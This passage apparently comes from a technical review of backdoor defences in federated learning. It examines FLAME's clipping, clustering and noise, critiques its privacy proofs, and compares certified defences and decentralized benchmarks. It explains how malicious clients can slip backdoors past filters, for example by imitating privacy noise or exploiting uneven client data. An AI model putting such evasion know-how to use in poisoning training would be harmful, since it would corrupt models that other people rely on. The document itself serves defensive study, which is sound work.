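Clipping limits the length of each update to S, so the average of the admitted updates also has length at most S. In all three models, the noise is therefore longer than this average. The model can still improve because the noise is spread thinly over millions of directions, while the clients' updates add up in the directions that matter for the task.

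The same spreading makes it hard for noise to cancel a backdoor. Suppose the server admits 80 updates and one of them, with length S, is malicious. That update moves the average by S/80 = 0.0125S in the attacker's chosen direction. In the image model, the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.001S, so the shift is 12.5 standard deviations, and noise will practically never cancel it. If 20 of the 80 updates are malicious and point in the same direction, they move the average by 0.25S, or 250 standard deviations.

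If S stays constant and honest clients do not counteract the malicious updates, the attacker's push grows faster than the noise as rounds accumulate. After 100 rounds, one malicious update per round has moved the model by 1.25S. The random numbers partly cancel one another, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of rounds and reaches 0.01S, which makes the push 125 standard deviations.

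For network traffic, the single malicious update is only 1.25 times the noise's standard deviation, because λ is ten times larger. FLAME's usual noise is therefore strongest, compared with a malicious update, on the task Nguyen and colleagues used to measure the savings.

Noise could still work if the attacker can use only a small part of each update for the backdoor. In a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, the malicious update changes the score for a trigger input x by 0.0125S · |x| · c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the update and x. The noise changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001S · |x|. This is at least as large as the backdoor's effect only if c is at most 0.08, meaning that no more than about 8% of the update's length points in the direction of x. An attacker who has to imitate honest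 updates very closely might be limited to that, but FLAME's first two steps do not enforce such a limit.

Honest training could also make the noise more effective over time. Noise damages both the main task and the backdoor, but honest clients repair only the main task, because their data contain no triggers. The backdoor could therefore fade over many rounds after the attacker has left, though malicious clients who keep taking part could repair it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

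Earlier results fit this arithmetic. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a noise level of 0.1. If that is a standard deviation, it was 0.0067 times their clipping bound S, almost seven times FLAME's λ for text. With 5% of clients malicious, the attacker could move the average by up to 0.05S, or 7.5 standard deviations of the noise, and the backdoor partly survived. Fenaux and colleagues describe FLAME's noise as a defence against attacks by a few clients, and argue that many clients sending short malicious updates can overcome it.

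### Comparison with other defences

Nguyen and colleagues compared FLAME with six other defences against the constrain-and-scale attack. Each cell gives the backdoor success rate, followed by main-task accuracy.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.7% | – / 92.2% | – / 100% |
| Plain averaging | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
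| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 52.3% | 100% / 99.2% |
| Auror | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 26.1% | 100% / 96.6% |
| AFA | 100% / 22.4% | 0% / 91.7% | 100% / 87.4% |
| Clipping and noise | 14.0% / 18.9% | 0% / 78.9% | 14.8% / 82.3% |
| Median of each weight | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

Clipping and noise without clustering weakened the backdoor on all three datasets but lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 17.7 percentage points compared with a model trained without an attack. FLAME stopped the attack on all three and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues do not give the bound and noise level they used for clipping and noise alone, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

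Taking the median of each weight also stopped the backdoor on all three datasets. The resulting model was nearly as accurate as FLAME's on Reddit but 41.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. An operator training a text model might therefore consider the median, which needs neither a clustering algorithm nor a noise level.

FLAME reduced accuracy more against some other attacks on CIFAR-10. An attack that uses rare inputs as triggers succeeded 42.8% of the time without a defence and 4.0% with FLAME, but main-task accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%. Against an attack that limits how far the malicious model strays from the global one, the success rate fell from 56.1% to 0.5% and accuracy from 68.8% to 65.1%. These two results contradict Nguyen and colleagues' claim that FLAME reduces accuracy by less than 0.4% in all experiments.

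Their combination of two-group k-means with fixed clipping and noise used a clipping bound of 1.0 and σ = 0.01. The noise's standard deviation was therefore 0.01 times the bound, ten times FLAME's λ for images, and the length of the whole noise vector was about 16 times the bound. Even with this much noise, the backdoor that the earlier steps had let through still had a 51.9% success rate, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 60.2%.

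### What clustering added in a later test

In 2026, Lian and colleagues compared FLAME with clipping and noise alone. Their experiment had 100 clients, four of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds. The malicious clients all used the same trigger and did not scale up their updates. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Clipping and noise: backdoor success | Clipping and noise: main-task accuracy | FLAME: backdoor success | FLAME: main-task accuracy | Malicious updates that FLAME admitted |
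|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.2% | 89.0% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.5% | 86.6% | 27.7% | 81.5% | 21.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST, FLAME almost eliminated a backdoor that clipping and noise alone had not stopped, and it lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, and the backdoor still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. On MNIST, clipping and noise alone were enough to stop the backdoor.

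Nguyen and colleagues found that clustering preserved accuracy, while in Lian and colleagues' test the version without clustering was more accurate. The results differ because the two teams chose the noise differently. In their experiment on network traffic, Nguyen and colleagues looked for enough noise to remove the backdoor, and that much noise ruined the model unless clustering came first. Lian and colleagues chose a level of clipping and noise that reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point, which was too low to stop the attack. Both results support using clustering, but in Lian and colleagues' test it weakened the backdoor and did not improve accuracy.

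The CIFAR-10 result also shows how few malicious updates an attacker needs. With four malicious clients out of 100 and ten clients per round, about 80 malicious updates reach the server in 200 rounds. FLAME admitted about 17 of them. With ten clients, FLAME's smallest majority is six, so one malicious update can move the average by up to S/6, or 0.17S. That is 170 times the standard deviation of the noise along one direction at FLAME's usual setting for images. Rounds of 100 clients would dilute each malicious update much more.

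Neither team reports a run with clustering and clipping but no noise. Such a run would show directly how much the noise contributes to the defense. If the backdoor success rate were the same without noise, an operator could leave the noise out and avoid the accuracy loss it causes.

### Signs of too much or too little noise

Too much noise lowers main-task accuracy, so an operator with some ordinary test data can detect it. The server can run the same test inputs through the model before and after adding the noise. A large drop in accuracy in one round means σ is too high, but a small drop is less conclusive, because repeated noise can slow training over many rounds.

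Noise does much more harm to some of a model's numbers than to others. In Lian and colleagues' initial calibration on CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.001 reduced accuracy by 19.9 percentage points in one network and 35.9 in another. They later found that their code had been passing batch-normalisation statistics through the defences, which broke the CIFAR-10 runs. These statistics are running averages and variances that the network uses to rescale signals between layers. A little noise can make a near-zero variance negative, which is meaningless. Lian and colleagues corrected the code and repeated the tests with σ = 0.0005. Anyone implementing FLAME should check which numbers the noise affects before attributing a sudden loss of accuracy to λ.

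A value of λ that suits a small model may also be too high for a large one, because the total length of the noise grows with the number of weights. With λ = 0.001 and 8 billion trained weights, it would be about 89S. *When the Aggregator Cheats (2026)* tested noise in the federated training of language models with 8 billion weights. The largest noise factor that kept training stable was 0.0001, while 0.0005 and 0.001 badly damaged it. Even 0.0001 reduced accuracy and left the backdoor in place. In that experiment the attacker was the server and each client added its own noise, so the result does not measure FLAME's protection. But it suggests that FLAME's λ for text, which Nguyen and colleagues tested on a model with 20 million weights, may not suit current language models.

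Too little noise is harder to notice, because a backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean one. *FedBAP (2025)* tested FLAME against three attacks, and the backdoors succeeded 99.5% to 100% of the time while main-task accuracy stayed at about 91%, within 1.3 points of plain averaging. An operator who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to increase the noise.

The noise may not have been the only problem in those experiments, since the filter may have admitted many malicious updates. Results for FLAME also vary between implementations and experiments. For example, CerP, one of the three attacks, succeeded only 10.6% of the time against FLAME in Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

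Before deployment, an operator can check for this problem by running the training with simulated clients, some of which plant a known backdoor, and measuring the backdoor success rate at several values of λ, including zero. The lowest value that removes the test backdoor is only a starting point, since a real attacker may use a different trigger, control more clients or take part for longer.

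## What the mathematical guarantee establishes

A backdoor success rate of 0% applies only to the attacks the researchers tried, while a proof could also cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. Nguyen and colleagues offer two theorems about noise, based on differential privacy, in support of FLAME.

### Differential privacy and sensitivity

Take a randomised algorithm M, such as training with added noise, and two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

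Pr[M(D₁) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. A small nonzero δ lets the probability exceed that limit by up to δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

A record can be one training example or everything a client contributes. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls privacy for the second kind of record user-level privacy. A defence against malicious clients needs user-level privacy because such a client can send any update, including one that no training data could have produced.

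The amount of noise required depends on the *sensitivity* of the computation f, which is the furthest its result can move when one record changes:

Δ = max |f(D₁) − f(D₂)|.

Suppose a server clips 100 updates to length S and averages them. Replacing one client's update can change the sum by at most 2S, if the new update points the opposite way, so the average has a sensitivity of 2S/100 = 0.02S. The classical formula for normally distributed noise is

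σ = (Δ / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ = 0.19S for every weight, 190 times the noise that FLAME adds to image models. With 10,000 clients in the round, σ = 0.0019S would be enough, because each client would have a hundredth of the influence. Dwork and Roth prove the formula only for ε below 1 in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the 2014 textbook that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

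### Why privacy should limit poisoning

If training on clean data almost never produces a model with a given backdoor, and changing one record barely affects the probability of any outcome, then training with one poisoned record will almost never produce such a model either. This holds however the attacker changes the record, because the definition covers every possible change.

Nguyen and colleagues build on work by Du, Jia and Song, who used differential privacy to reduce the influence of outliers and backdoor examples when all the data is in one place. Ma, Zhu and Hsu had made a similar argument for regression models. Xie and colleagues credit Ma, Zhu and Hsu with a lower bound on the expected value of a non-negative cost that the attacker wants to minimise. When δ is 0, poisoning one record cannot reduce this expected cost below e^(−ε) times its value under clean training.

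The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records or clients grows. Changing k of them is like making k single changes in a row, and each step can multiply the probability by e^ε. Xie and colleagues give the resulting rule, known as group privacy:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ E] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ E] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Suppose clean training produces a certain bad model 1% of the time, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. One malicious client can raise this to at most 1.7%, and five to at most 12.2%. With ten, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attack.

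FLAME is meant to withstand far more malicious clients than that. To keep the probability of the same 1% outcome from rising above about 10% when 40 of 100 clients are malicious, ε would have to be at most 0.058. The classical formula would then require noise with a standard deviation of 1.7S per weight on the average of 100 clipped updates, which would prevent the model from learning.

Each of these calculations covers one round, but the privacy loss accumulates over training. The simplest accounting adds up the values of ε, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.5 give a total of 50, though tighter methods give a smaller total. Naseri and colleagues point out that adding a little noise in every round, as Sun and colleagues did, results in a very large ε by the end of training.

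### Theorem 1: how much noise is enough

According to FLAME's first theorem, a differentially private model with clipping bound S is "backdoor-free" if the server adds its usual noise, σ = λS, with

λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Nguyen and colleagues define a model as "backdoor-free" if it has a sufficient level of differential privacy. This definition does not depend on how often the trigger works. They also do not say what level is sufficient, so any amount of noise meets the theorem's condition. If λ were one billionth, the formula would still hold with δ = 0.001 and an ε of about 3.8 billion.

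In the proof, D₁ is a clean dataset and D₂ is a backdoored one. Nguyen and colleagues infer from the definition that training will probably produce the same outputs on both, which eliminates the backdoor. This inference is reasonable if ε is small and the datasets differ in one record. But a malicious client can poison thousands of records, and several can do so at once. Nguyen and colleagues mention that the definition extends to larger differences, but their formula for λ has no term for the number of poisoned records or clients.

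They next have to deal with the fact that the server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot work out any sensitivities. They imagine adding enough noise to each local model to make it backdoor-free, and argue that the average of backdoor-free models is obviously backdoor-free too. If local model i has sensitivity Δᵢ, the variance of the noise in the average of n models is

(1/ε²) · 2 ln(1.25/δ) · (Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²) / n².

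This arithmetic is correct, so the server can add the noise once, after averaging. But noise that hides a backdoor in each local model does not necessarily hide it in their average. Suppose 20 of 100 updates push the model by an amount b in the same direction, and each local model has independent noise of standard deviation s along that direction. The average push is 0.2b, but the noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation falls to 0.1s. Relative to the noise, the backdoor is twice as large in the average as in any one malicious model. Nguyen and colleagues say that their intuition can be proved for an aggregation rule that tolerates malicious updates, but they do not prove that FLAME's rule tolerates them.

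To replace the unknown sensitivities with something the server can measure, they hypothesise that a model's sensitivity increases with its length. They then use the approximation

(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²) / n² ≈ S².

If every Δᵢ equals S, the left side is nS²/n² = S²/n, not S². With 100 clients, FLAME's noise has ten times the standard deviation that the argument requires. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why they use S², but it makes the defence safer. In the example with 20 malicious updates, the noise in the average would be s instead of 0.1s, and the ratio of backdoor to noise would be a fifth of that in a single malicious model.

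The assumption that each Δᵢ is at most S is less safe, because a short update is not evidence of low sensitivity. Sensitivity measures how far an update could move if the data were different, and two updates of length S can be 2S apart.

### A filter can make one client decisive

The proof also treats S and the set of averaged clients as fixed, although both depend on the updates. Suppose 101 clients each send an update of length S, with 50 updates pointing one way and 50 the opposite way. The remaining client can join either group. FLAME needs a cluster of 51, so it admits whichever group this client joins and drops the other 50 updates. By switching groups, the client can reverse the average, which moves it by 2S. If the server averaged all 101 clipped updates instead, the client could move the average by at most 2S/101.

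Honest updates will rarely split so evenly, but a differential-privacy proof has to cover the worst case. Clustering can therefore increase the sensitivity that the noise is supposed to hide.

The clipping bound S causes a similar difficulty, because changing one update can change the median length and therefore the amount of noise. In a model with 2.7 million weights, someone who knew the average before the noise was added could estimate the noise's standard deviation to within about 0.04%. If replacing one client changed S by 1%, that person could tell which of two datasets the server had used from the amount of noise alone. Andrew and colleagues' adaptive clipping avoids this problem by using a noisy count to set the bound.

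### Theorem 2: why filtering should reduce the noise

Theorem 2 is meant to explain why FLAME needs less noise after clustering and clipping. It holds that backdoored models have high sensitivity if they are very long or point in a very different direction from honest ones. Removing or shortening those models should then leave only low-sensitivity models, which need less noise.

Nguyen and colleagues prove it only for linear models, where the output for an input x is

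f(w; x) = w · x = |w| · |x| · cos θ.

The argument is that changing the length |w| or the angle θ changes the output, so a poisoned model must have high sensitivity. But θ is the angle between the model and an input, while clustering compares the angles between clients' models. Two models can point in different directions and be equally sensitive. For example, w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) are at right angles, but both give outputs from −1 to 1 over all inputs of length at most 1. The argument works better for length, since doubling w doubles the range of outputs.

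The proof also uses "sensitivity" differently from the definition. In the definition, sensitivity is a property of a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a result, and it is a maximum over all possible datasets. In the proof, f is a finished model that takes a single input. A finished model's strong reaction to its inputs does not show how much changing one training record would alter the training result.

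Even if the theorem were correct, it would not affect how much noise FLAME adds. The server computes S from all n updates, including those it drops, and λ is constant within a task, so the amount of noise is the same no matter how many malicious updates the filter removes.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that proving this kind of security for neural networks is an open problem even when all the data is in one place. They rely on experiments instead, particularly their measurements of how much noise removes a backdoor from a model of smart-home traffic. All the models in FLAME's main experiments are neural networks, so the proof covers none of them.

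### The published values of ε

Nguyen and colleagues describe their privacy parameters as standard and give ε and λ for each task, but not δ. Rearranging their formula gives

δ = 1.25 · exp(−(λε)² / 2).

For images, λε = 0.001 × 3,705 = 3.705, so δ = 1.25 · exp(−6.86) = 0.0013.

| Task | ε | λ | Implied δ | Number of digits in e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,705 | 0.001 | 0.0013 | 1,610 |
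| Network traffic | 395 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 172 |
| Text | 4,191 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1,821 |

These values of ε are hundreds or thousands of times too large for the formula to give a useful privacy bound. Even if a backdoor had a probability of one in 10^1,600 under clean training, the bound for images would allow poisoning to make it certain. For comparison, *Your Privacy My Cloak* uses ε = 20 for some of its image models and describes that as relatively weak privacy.

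FLAME's noise does not even achieve these weak guarantees if the sensitivity is S, as the proof assumes. For noise with a fixed standard deviation σ, let r = Δ/σ. The smallest δ that goes with a given ε is

δ = Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε · Φ(−r/2 − ε/r),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Unlike the classical formula, this one holds for every ε. With λ = 0.001, r is 1,000. The two possible averages are 1,000 standard deviations apart, so the noise practically never makes one look like the other. The formula gives a δ of almost exactly 1, not 0.0013, and a δ of 1 allows anything. The same is true for the other two tasks.

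If we ignore the problems with clustering and the median, and assume that the server always averages the same 51 clients with a fixed S, replacing one client moves the average by at most 2S/51, or 0.039S. These assumptions favor FLAME. At δ = 0.00001, its noise for images then gives an ε of about 935 for one client in one round. For network traffic, where λ is ten times larger, ε is about 24, but even this value allows the probability of a backdoor to rise by a factor of more than ten billion.

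None of this changes FLAME's measured results, because the server performs the same steps whether or not the theorems hold. An operator can still treat λ as a setting that worked in certain tests. The proof for the median clipping bound and the mS/L limit on malicious clients' influence also remain valid, because neither uses differential privacy. They limit how far the model moves, but they don't prevent that movement from containing a backdoor.

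### Certificates that count malicious clients

A certificate is a guarantee about a particular prediction that holds for attacks up to a stated limit. Xie and colleagues derive certificates from user-level differential privacy. The server clips client updates and adds noise, as in central differential privacy, and tracks the total ε over all rounds.

A *certified prediction* guarantees that the label for a given input stays the same whatever up to k malicious clients do. A second guarantee, *certified attack inefficacy*, limits how far k malicious clients can reduce the attacker's cost (the quantity the attacker tries to minimize), as in the argument by Ma, Zhu and Hsu.

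A simplified calculation shows how the certified prediction follows from group privacy. Suppose that, averaged over the randomness of clean training, the model gives the right label a confidence of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05. If δ is negligible, k malicious clients can reduce 0.90 by a factor of at most e^(kε) and increase 0.05 by at most the same factor. The right label stays ahead as long as

k < ln(0.90 / 0.05) / (2ε) = 1.45 / ε.

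With a total ε of 0.5, the prediction is safe against two malicious clients, and with an ε of 0.1 it is safe against 14. With FLAME's published ε for images, the limit would be 0.0004 of a client, so the guarantee would not cover even one malicious client.

Xie and colleagues tested their certificates on MNIST, CIFAR and tweets against five types of poisoning. Stronger privacy always improved certified attack inefficacy. It improved certified predictions only up to a point, because too much noise makes the model less confident in the right label, so a very noisy model can be hard to attack but useless. The bounds on attack cost were usually close to the measured cost when few clients were poisoned or the attack was strong. Methods with the same ε gave different certificates, depending, for example, on whether the server clipped each layer separately or the whole update.

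Cao, Jia and Gong proposed a certificate that does not need noise. The server trains hundreds of global models, each on a random subset of clients, and the models vote on every input. A malicious client can influence only the models whose subsets include it.

Suppose there are 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and each model is trained on ten clients. About 18% of the models then include at least one malicious client. If 80% of the models vote for the right label and 10% for the runner-up, the attacker can at worst change this to 62% against 28%. The right label would still win with up to about 42 malicious clients. This certificate covers any attack by that many clients, but the server has to run federated training hundreds of times. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) left the method out of its comparison for that reason.

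### CRFL: certifying against small triggers

In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed a certificate that needs only one global model. Like FLAME, CRFL uses clipping and noise, but it clips the whole model instead of individual updates, does not filter out clients, and also adds noise when the model makes predictions.

1. In each training round, the server averages the updates and clips the resulting model to a maximum length. It then adds normally distributed noise to every weight, except in the last round.
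2. After training, the server makes M copies of the model and adds different noise to each. It uses the same copies for every input.
3. For each input, the copies vote on the label. The server uses the vote shares to calculate a lower bound on the winner's true probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's.
4. If the winner's lower bound is above the runner-up's upper bound, the server returns the label and a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

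The server needs the bounds because M copies give only an estimate. With 1,000 copies and an error tolerance of 0.001, the margin is √(ln(1,000)/2,000), or about 0.06. Vote shares of 80% and 15% become bounds of 74% and 21%, so the server can certify the label. Shares of 52% and 45% become bounds of 46% and 51%, so the server abstains.

The radius is the size of the largest backdoor the guarantee covers, measured by how much the attacker has changed the training examples and their labels. If the change is within the radius, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack. An 8-by-8 white square on a black background changes 64 pixels from 0 to 1, so the change to the picture has length √64 = 8. A change of length 1 can turn only one pixel from black to white.

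CRFL can certify robustness to backdoors up to a size that depends on the number of malicious clients, the share of their data that they poison and the number of training iterations. The proof compares a clean training run with a poisoned one and measures how close the two models are after each round.

The proof also assumes that all malicious clients attack once, in the same round, and then behave honestly. They may scale up their updates in that round, so the certificate covers a form of model replacement. It does not cover attacks repeated round after round, which FLAME is designed to withstand.

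*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) compares CRFL with a newer method, WPCRA. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a method both labels correctly and certifies.

| Setting | CRFL: ordinary accuracy | CRFL: certified accuracy | WPCRA: ordinary accuracy | WPCRA: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, 4 malicious | 70.2% | 67.5% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
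| 20 clients, 3 malicious | 71.6% | 68.8% | 76.8% | 76.1% |

In both settings, CRFL certified most of the inputs it labelled correctly. The certified accuracies do not show how large a trigger the certificates cover. The comparison reports radii of −0.275 and 0.151 for CRFL and about 4.6 and 4.5 for WPCRA. A radius cannot be negative, so these values may be logarithms.

Protecting a model against larger triggers can greatly reduce its accuracy. Fang and Chen tested CRFL on photographs with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 stopped two older attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, but their own attack, which adapts the trigger to the model, succeeded almost 100% of the time. When they raised the noise until the certified radius covered the trigger, CRFL stopped their attack in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy compared with plain averaging.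 They still recommend CRFL to operators who can accept lower accuracy.

### FLIP: a guarantee that depends on finding the trigger

*FLIP*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, relies on honest clients to defend the global model. Each honest client looks for a small pattern that makes the current model misclassify the client's images. It adds the pattern to some of them, keeps the correct labels, and trains on them along with its ordinary data. This counteracts the malicious clients' training. Once the model is finished, the system rejects any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold.

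The proof is for logistic regression with one honest and one malicious client. In logistic regression, the loss on an example is

ln(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_c)) − s_y,

where s₁ to s_c are the model's scores for the c classes and y is the label. If the defence changes every score by an amount between a and b, the logarithm also changes by an amount between a and b. Zhang and colleagues use this to bound how much the defence changes the loss on backdoored and clean examples.

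The main result of Zhang and colleagues is that the defence does not reduce the model's loss on backdoored examples if no pixel of the trigger recovered by the honest client differs from the real trigger by more than a certain amount. The backdoor therefore does not get stronger, although the guaranteed improvement can be zero. An operator cannot check the condition without knowing the real trigger. Zhang and colleagues also restrict the method to fixed patterns added to a picture, which excludes semantic triggers such as the racing stripes.

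They tested FLIP on neural networks, which the proof does not cover. In these tests, malicious clients took part in every round.

| Dataset | Plain averaging: backdoor success | Plain averaging: main-task accuracy | Krum: backdoor success | Krum: main-task accuracy | FLIP: backdoor success | FLIP: main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 98.7% | 0.1% | 97.6% | 1.9% | 96.6% |
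| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 80.4% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 17.7% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 77.8% | 18.8% | 40.3% | 22.9% | 71.3% |

FLIP greatly weakened the backdoor on all three datasets. Krum did better than FLIP on MNIST by both measures and about as well on Fashion-MNIST, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the existing defences failed in this setting. FLIP clearly outperformed Krum only on CIFAR-10, where Krum ruined the model's accuracy.

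### When clients add the privacy noise

In local differential privacy, unlike in FLAME, the clients add the noise, so they do not have to trust the server. The guarantee limits the effect of one record at a client that follows the protocol, but it does not limit what a malicious client sends.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* tested how this affects backdoors. In one experiment on MNIST, each round had 30 clients, six of them malicious. The honest clients trained with ε = 5, and the server ran FLAME.

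| What the malicious clients did | Malicious updates admitted | Honest updates admitted | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the noise | 2% | 70% | 11.4% |
| Added the required noise | 37% | 59% | 69.3% |
| Coordinated to imitate the noise | 92% | 44% | 99.99% |

Without noise, FLAME removed almost all the malicious updates, which were easy to tell apart from the honest ones. When the malicious clients imitated the noise, the filter made the attack stronger. It kept about 16 of the 30 updates, a bare majority, and raised the malicious share from a fifth to roughly a third.

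Stronger privacy for the honest clients meant more noise in their updates, which made the attacker's imitations harder to detect. With weaker privacy (ε of 10 instead of 5), FLAME accepted only 9% of the imitating updates, and the backdoor success rate was 11.2%. Across all the datasets and defences in the main comparison, the imitation attack's average success rate was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% when malicious clients added the required noise and 51.9% when they skipped it.

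The paper also tested whether noise from the server could make up for this. On MNIST, increasing the server's noise lowered the backdoor success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but also lowered main-task accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%, little better than guessing among ten digits. The honest updates carried noise from both the clients and the server, while the malicious clients' own noise cancelled out when the updates were added together.

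## When honest clients' data differ

Ordinary differences between people's data scatter honest updates, as privacy noise does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected in 2018 that the filters of the time assumed IID data, which federated learning does not have, and that the filters weakened backdoors but also discarded updates. FLAME does not state any assumption about the data, but its clustering works only if honest updates are closer to each other than to malicious ones.

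### How uneven data hides a malicious update

Suppose every honest update has a part of length a that all clients share, because they are learning the same task, and a part of length b that comes from the client's own data. The personal parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared part. A malicious update copies the shared part and adds a backdoor part of length m, also at right angles to everything else. The cosines between updates are then

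- a² / (a² + b²) for two honest updates,
- a² / √((a² + b²)(a² + m²)) for a malicious update and an honest one.

The second cosine is larger whenever m is less than b, which means the malicious update is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to each other. An attacker can therefore hide a larger backdoor when honest clients differ more. The condition is the same if we measure squared distances between updates, as FLAME's formula in effect does.

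With a = 1 and b = 2, two honest updates have a cosine distance of 0.80. A malicious update with m = 1 is 0.68 away from each of them. An update from an honest client with rare data, whose personal part has length 4, is 0.89 away from each. A filter strict enough to drop the malicious update would also drop this client's update, as HDBSCAN dropped E in the seven-client example. Loosening the filter when updates scatter, as FAROS does, keeps more honest updates but also more malicious ones.

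### Two ways to simulate uneven data

Researchers usually divide a public dataset among simulated clients. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, split their CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups, one for each class. Each client gets a set fraction of its images from its group's class and the rest at random. When that fraction is 0%, the data are IID, and when it is 100%, a client in the cat group has only cat images.

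The other method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. For each class, the researcher draws one share per client and divides the images of that class accordingly. A parameter α controls how unequal the shares are. With K clients, a share has a mean of 1/K and a standard deviation of

√( (1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (Kα + 1) ).

With 20 clients, a client's mean share of a class is 5%. At α = 100 the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so the clients get nearly equal shares. At α = 0.5 it is 6.6 points, and a few clients hold most of the class while many have almost none. Splitting the data this way also gives clients different amounts of data.

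Both methods change only how often each class occurs, but real clients differ in other ways too. For example, two hospitals may see the same diseases in similar proportions but use different scanners.

### FLAME's tests on CIFAR-10

Nguyen and colleagues raised the fixed class share from 0% to 100% while attacking FLAME with constrain-and-scale. At low shares, the server admitted only honest updates. When the data were very uneven, the filter no longer detected the poisoned models, but the backdoor success rate stayed at 0% at every share. Main-task accuracy fell from 91.9% at a share of 60% to 91.0% at 100%. They also varied α under an attack that uses rare inputs as triggers, and report that FLAME stopped it at every value.

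The amount of noise FLAME adds does not depend on what its filter catches, which contradicts the explanation that accuracy fell because FLAME adds more noise when the filter misses poisoned models. Uneven data may instead have made the updates longer, which would increase the noise.

The measurements come from a round in which the model was close to convergence and already recognised all ten classes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that being close to convergence kept the loss of accuracy small. At a share of 100%, each class belongs to only ten of the 100 clients. If clients with the same class group together first, the server can reach its majority with six classes and drop the other four. Dropping four classes for one round does little harm to a trained model, but if the server dropped the same classes from the start, the model might never learn them. A single late round also cannot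 reveal backdoor leakage.

The filter can still work when clients' data are uneven. FLAME admitted no malicious updates on the Reddit and smart-home datasets, which were already divided among real users and devices.

### The same defences without a server

Decentralized learning has no server. Each client sends its model directly to its neighbours in a network and combines the models it receives with its own. Every client therefore ends up with a slightly different model and has to run its own defence. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) points out that a client sees only its neighbours' updates and that its own data bias the statistics it uses to judge them. This weakens clustering and distance-based rules such as Krum.

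In August 2026, *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han) tested 13 defences in such a network, with 20 clients and ten neighbours each. Three clients were malicious, so most of every client's neighbours were honest. For uneven data, it used a Dirichlet α of 0.5. The attacks were Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in weights that honest training barely changes, and A3FL and IBA, which also optimise the trigger.

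The table shows the highest backdoor success rate among the honest clients' models. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. In self-clipping, a client limits how far its neighbours' models can shift its own model.

| Attack | Defence | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | GTSRB, even data | GTSRB, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | FLAME | 14.8% | 23.9% | 10.6% | 6.4% |
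| Neurotoxin | Multi-Krum | 12.8% | 20.5% | 6.0% | 77.3% |
| Neurotoxin | Self-clipping | 66.1% | 69.4% | 62.7% | 83.2% |
| A3FL | FLAME | 40.0% | 43.6% | 4.7% | 36.4% |
| A3FL | Multi-Krum | 37.0% | 77.6% | 4.9% | 85.1% |
| A3FL | Self-clipping | 37.1% | 38.8% | 67.2% | 89.8% |
| IBA | FLAME | 87.4% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| IBA | Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| IBA | Self-clipping | 80.9% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 86.6% |

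Uneven data raised the average attack success rate across the three attacks and two datasets from 24% to 71% against Multi-Krum, and from 28% to 44% against FLAME. FLAME was slightly worse than Multi-Krum when clients had similar data, but much better when their data differed. Self-clipping was a weak defense in both cases.

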